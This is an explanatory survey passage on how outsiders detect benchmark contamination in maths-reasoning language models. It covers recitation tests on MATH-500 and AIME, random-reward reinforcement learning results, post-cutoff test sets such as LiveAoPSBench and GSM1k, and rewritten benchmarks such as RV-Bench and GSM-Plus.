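A filter that compares training questions with a test needs the training data, which the developers of most leading models keep private. Outsiders usually have only the model and its published scores. To check a score, they can give the model part of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest, test it on questions newer than its training data, or test it on rewritten versions of the original questions.

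### Reciting the rest of a question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut test questions short and had models continue the text. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, about when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect n-th power, word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors, and added five answer choices.

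Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The table shows the Qwen model's results on five tests. LiveMathBench is a set of 100 problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model.

| Test | Questions | Rest rebuilt exactly from 60% | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from the full question |
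|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

On the 2024 AIME, the model solved four problems whether it saw the full questions or only the first 40% of each. On the 2025 contest, it solved five when given the full questions and none when given only the first 60% of each. Its 2024 score therefore seems to come largely from memory, yet it is no higher than its 2025 score.

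The length of the opening given to the model matters, because the last few words of a maths question are often easy to guess. When given 80% of each question, even Llama3.1-8B rebuilt 17.8% of the questions in MATH-500.

Many of the students in studies of rewriting are Qwen2.5 models, and their developers often report MATH-500 scores. Two students trained from the same model start with the same memorized material, so comparing their scores is a more reliable way to judge the training methods than reading either score alone. The comparison can still mislead, because one method may score higher only by making that material easier to recall.

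### Random rewards that seemed to work

Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for a Llama model.

Part of the gain came from the format of the prompt. The Qwen model scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given the bare question, but only 50.6% when given the question in the standard chat format. The usual measurement starts from the lower score, so much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to the higher one. Wang and Heckel found a similar effect in their experiments on task familiarity.

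The team attributes the rest to memory, and their explanation depends on how GRPO limits each update. The algorithm limits how far an update can move a word's probability, in their example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Between those limits, random rewards cancel out on average. Below the lower limit they tend to push the probability up, and above the upper limit they tend to push it down. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only net push it can receive is upwards. A word at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the random rewards mostly cancel out. Training on random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model is already sure of, including memorised answers.

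To test this, the team built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. No model can have seen them before. The answers are often long decimals, so the team replaced the usual reward of 1 or 0 with one that gives partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 20, an answer of 20.5 earns about 0.74 and an answer of 30 earns 0.25.

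With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. With random rewards, its training was unstable and brought little lasting gain. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made its performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier results. Their experiment with RandomCalculation shows well enough that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH in other ways besides having new questions. It tests long calculations, which need little of the reasoning in MATH, and its reward works differently. New problems in the style of MATH would have made a closer comparison.

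### What the recitation test misses

A model trained on paraphrases of a benchmark's questions can easily pass the recitation test. A model trained on Yang and colleagues' reworded GSM8K questions might complete an original question with the reworded text. An exact-match check would then miss the contamination, even though such training gave very high scores on GSM8K.

A looser comparison doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues also scored how much of the original wording appeared in the continuation in the same order. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78 out of 100 on MATH-500 and 33 on LiveMathBench, whose questions it could not have memorised. A memorised paraphrase and a good guess would probably both score between the two. Checking whether the model gets the right answer from half a question may work better, but the team didn't try it on a model trained on rewritten copies.

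Fine-tuning can also hide memorised text. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of them exactly, while the chat version completed 7.4%. The chat version was fine-tuned from the base version, which had plainly seen the test, so its low figure doesn't make its score more trustworthy. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that contamination detectors become much less reliable on reasoning models, so a clean result is weak evidence that such a model never saw the test.

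### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. GSM1k, a 2024 set in the style of GSM8K, was an early attempt to test models this way on grade-school maths. Its developers matched it to GSM8K on the share of questions people solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers, and kept the questions private to prevent leaks (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Inference-Time Decontamination*). Some models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading ones did not.

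Because the two tests match closely, their scores are comparable, but a student trained on rewrites of GSM8K's training questions has also practised the style of both. Equal scores therefore rule out only memorization of particular test questions.

Writing new problems by hand is expensive. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates the work with LiveAoPSBench, which collects problems from Art of Problem Solving, a forum for contest mathematics. Two models separately rewrite each posted solution, and the system drops the problem if their final answers differ. It also drops any problem that shares a run of eight words with common training sets. The first version had 3,863 problems posted between January and August 2024. Graduate students checked about a tenth of them and judged 92% of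 the answers correct and 5% wrong, while the other 3% had no definite answer.

Every model the team tested was less accurate on problems from 2024 than on those from 2023, with drops of 2.4% to 23.6% over 18 months. The team suggests that leaked problems may have raised the earlier scores. The newer problems could also be harder, and one model's drop isn't enough to distinguish the two causes. The wide range of drops across models is better evidence of leaks, since harder problems should lower every model's score, though not by the same amount.

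A problem can also be older than the forum post it appears in. Mahdavi and colleagues compared the forum's problems with NuminaMath, a training set released in July 2024. They found ten-word matches for 13.24% of the problems posted in early 2023, and still for 6.88% of those posted between May and August 2024. They acknowledge that rephrased old problems may remain in the test.

Contests avoid this problem because their organisers set new questions each year. But one year of the AIME is a very small test, so a lead of one or two problems means little. Contests also go out of date quickly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, released in September 2024, could already reproduce a fifth of that year's AIME questions. It could not reproduce any from 2025, which is reassuring for *Question Begets Question*, because that paper trained the same model and graded it on the 2025 and 2026 contests.

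### Rewriting the test

Rewriting can also partly repair a leaked test, because changing a question should lower the score of a model that has memorised it but not of a model that can solve it.

Zhu and colleagues flag questions whose text a model predicts suspiciously well. For GSM8K, GPT-4 then rewrites each flagged question with a new story but the same numbers and steps. If the model still predicts the new version too well, GPT-4 rewrites it again, up to three times.

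To test the method, the team trained LLaMA-2-7B on half of the GSM8K test set. Before training, the model solved 12.6% of each half. Afterwards it solved 40.1% of the leaked half and 18.6% of the other, so the leak inflated its score by about 21.5 points. Rewriting every leaked question lowered the score on that half from 40.1% to 28.8%, which removed just over half of the inflation. The rest remained even though the stories had changed, presumably because the model had learned the calculations as well as the wording. When the team relied on its detector, which found only 62.7% of the leaked questions, the score fell less, to 30.9%.

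In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) built RV-Bench by turning 115 problems from the MATH test into small programs that draw random numbers and compute the new answer. They made five versions of each problem. GSM-Symbolic had already done something similar for GSM8K. GSM-Plus makes broader changes, including extra steps, and RePro accepts a new version only if it comes with a machine-checked proof of its answer.

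The table gives accuracy on the original questions and on the rewritten ones.

| Rewritten test | Model | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' new stories, every GSM8K question | Phi-3-mini | 79.8 | 73.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.7 | 39.7 |
| RV-Bench, new numbers for MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| GSM-Plus, eight kinds of change to GSM8K | GPT-4 | 93.3 | 85.6 |
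| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.6 | 61.2 |

The small Qwen model beat GPT-4o on the original MATH problems but fell behind on the rewritten ones. That fits the evidence that the Qwen2.5 family had memorised parts of MATH, although the small model led by only five problems on the originals.

### Harder questions or wrong answers

A model may score lower on rewritten questions because it memorized the originals. The rewritten questions may also be harder, or their stored answers may be wrong, so that correct solutions are marked as mistakes.

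The effect of wrong answers is easy to estimate. Suppose a model solves a share p of the rewritten questions, a share w of the stored answers is wrong, and the model never happens to match a wrong one. Its measured score is then

(1 − w) × p

Zhou and colleagues found that 12.9% of the stored answers were wrong for one earlier rewriting method on GSM8K. At that error rate, a model that solves 90% of the questions would score about 78%, a drop of 12 points even if it had memorised nothing.

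Under this formula, wrong reference answers lower the strongest models' scores the most. But on RV-Bench's MATH problems, weaker models tended to lose more, with a correlation of −0.72 between accuracy on the new versions and the size of the drop. Wrong reference answers are therefore unlikely to be the main cause there, but they may explain part of what the best models lost. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 originals and got 43 of the 575 new versions wrong. On seven problems, it solved at most one of the five new versions, so those seven account for at least 28 of the 43 errors. This concentration could mean that a few of the programs are faulty, or that random numbers make a few problems much harder.

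Random numbers can make a problem harder. In one original problem, a right triangle has shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is 5/13. A new version has shorter sides of 16 and 10, so the longest side is √356 and the answer is 0.85 after rounding. Hong and colleagues controlled the size of the numbers by hand and found no significant rise in calculation errors. But accuracy also fell on the 115 RV-Bench questions they adapted from programming exercises, which models are less likely to have practised as maths problems. GPT-4o lost 11.7 points on those and 6.8 on MATH. This suggests that some of the drop comes from the new numbers themselves.

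One way to check whether rewriting changed a test's difficulty is to give the original and rewritten questions to a model that has not seen the test. Zhu and colleagues did this with the untrained LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 12.6% on the originals and 13.3% on the rewritten questions. The similar scores are reassuring, but the check is not very sensitive, because a model that fails seven questions in eight has little room to do worse.

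Comparing two models on the same rewrites gives a better estimate of contamination than one model's full drop in score. Mistral-7B kept 95.2% of its original score when Zhu and colleagues rewrote every question, and their detector had flagged almost none of GSM8K as familiar to it. If Mistral-7B's whole loss came from faulty or harder rewrites, and Phi-3-mini lost the same proportion for the same reason, Phi-3-mini would have scored about 76.0%. It scored 73.0%, so memorization could explain three points of its 6.8-point drop, though three points is only about 40 questions.

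People can also test whether altered questions are harder. Li and colleagues had three people answer 50 GSM8K questions and their 400 altered versions in GSM-Plus, and the altered ones were no harder for them. Annotators had also corrected the 18.85% of GPT-4's rewrites that were faulty, so wrong reference answers are unlikely to explain much of the models' drop in score. But a question that is no harder for people can still be harder for a model. One altered question says that Paul lost 0.25 of his marbles instead of 1/4, and a 13-billion-parameter model subtracted 0.25 from the number of marbles.

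The pattern of losses in GSM-Plus also doesn't look much like memorisation. Paraphrases and new numbers of the same length barely affected the models, although those changes should hurt a model that repeats memorised solutions. Most of the models lost more than 40% of their accuracy when a question had an extra step. GSM-Symbolic's harder versions show a similar weakness, since Röpke and colleagues' untrained student lost more than ten points with each added clause.

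Zhou and colleagues come closest to ruling out wrong reference answers, because every question in RePro has a proof. Some models still did much worse on the new versions. Qwen2-1.5B dropped 21.1 points on the easiest level of MATH, and Llama-3.2-3B dropped at every level, by up to 15.1 points. Other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer or no longer relied on a diagram. The size of a model's drop was almost uncorrelated with how much the wording or numbers had changed, and had a weak positive correlation with the length of the solution and proof. Rewriting can therefore make a test easier or harder, so a change in one model's score doesn't measure how much of the test it had memorised.

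### MetaMath on altered questions

GSM-Plus is also the best available check on whether training on rewrites teaches a model more than how to answer the test's own questions, because Li and colleagues ran it on four MetaMath models and the models they were trained from. The table leaves out the altered questions that lack a needed fact, which have no answer.

| Starting model | GSM8K before | Altered before | GSM8K after MetaMath | Altered after MetaMath |
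|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.4 | 9.3 | 66.7 | 49.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 25.4 | 18.9 | 70.8 | 53.7 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 56.7 | 45.7 | 82.1 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 29.1 | 77.8 | 61.2 |

MetaMath's training raised scores on the altered questions by 19 to 40 points, roughly three-quarters or more of the gain on GSM8K itself. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to questions with new numbers, reversed tasks and added steps, so the models had not simply memorised GSM8K's questions.

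The 7B MetaMath model lost only a slightly smaller share of its score on the altered questions than its starting model did, and the larger LLaMA models improved no more than that. The share fell from 26% to 24% at 13B and rose from 19% to 22% at 70B. Mistral improved more, from 26% to 21%. The comparison is a little uneven because the starting models' prompts included eight worked examples before each question to show the format.

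The altered questions are still grade-school word problems, so the gain could be specific to that style. Zhu and colleagues' new stories also would not expose a model trained on many rewrites of the test itself, and they acknowledge that their method has limited effect in that case.
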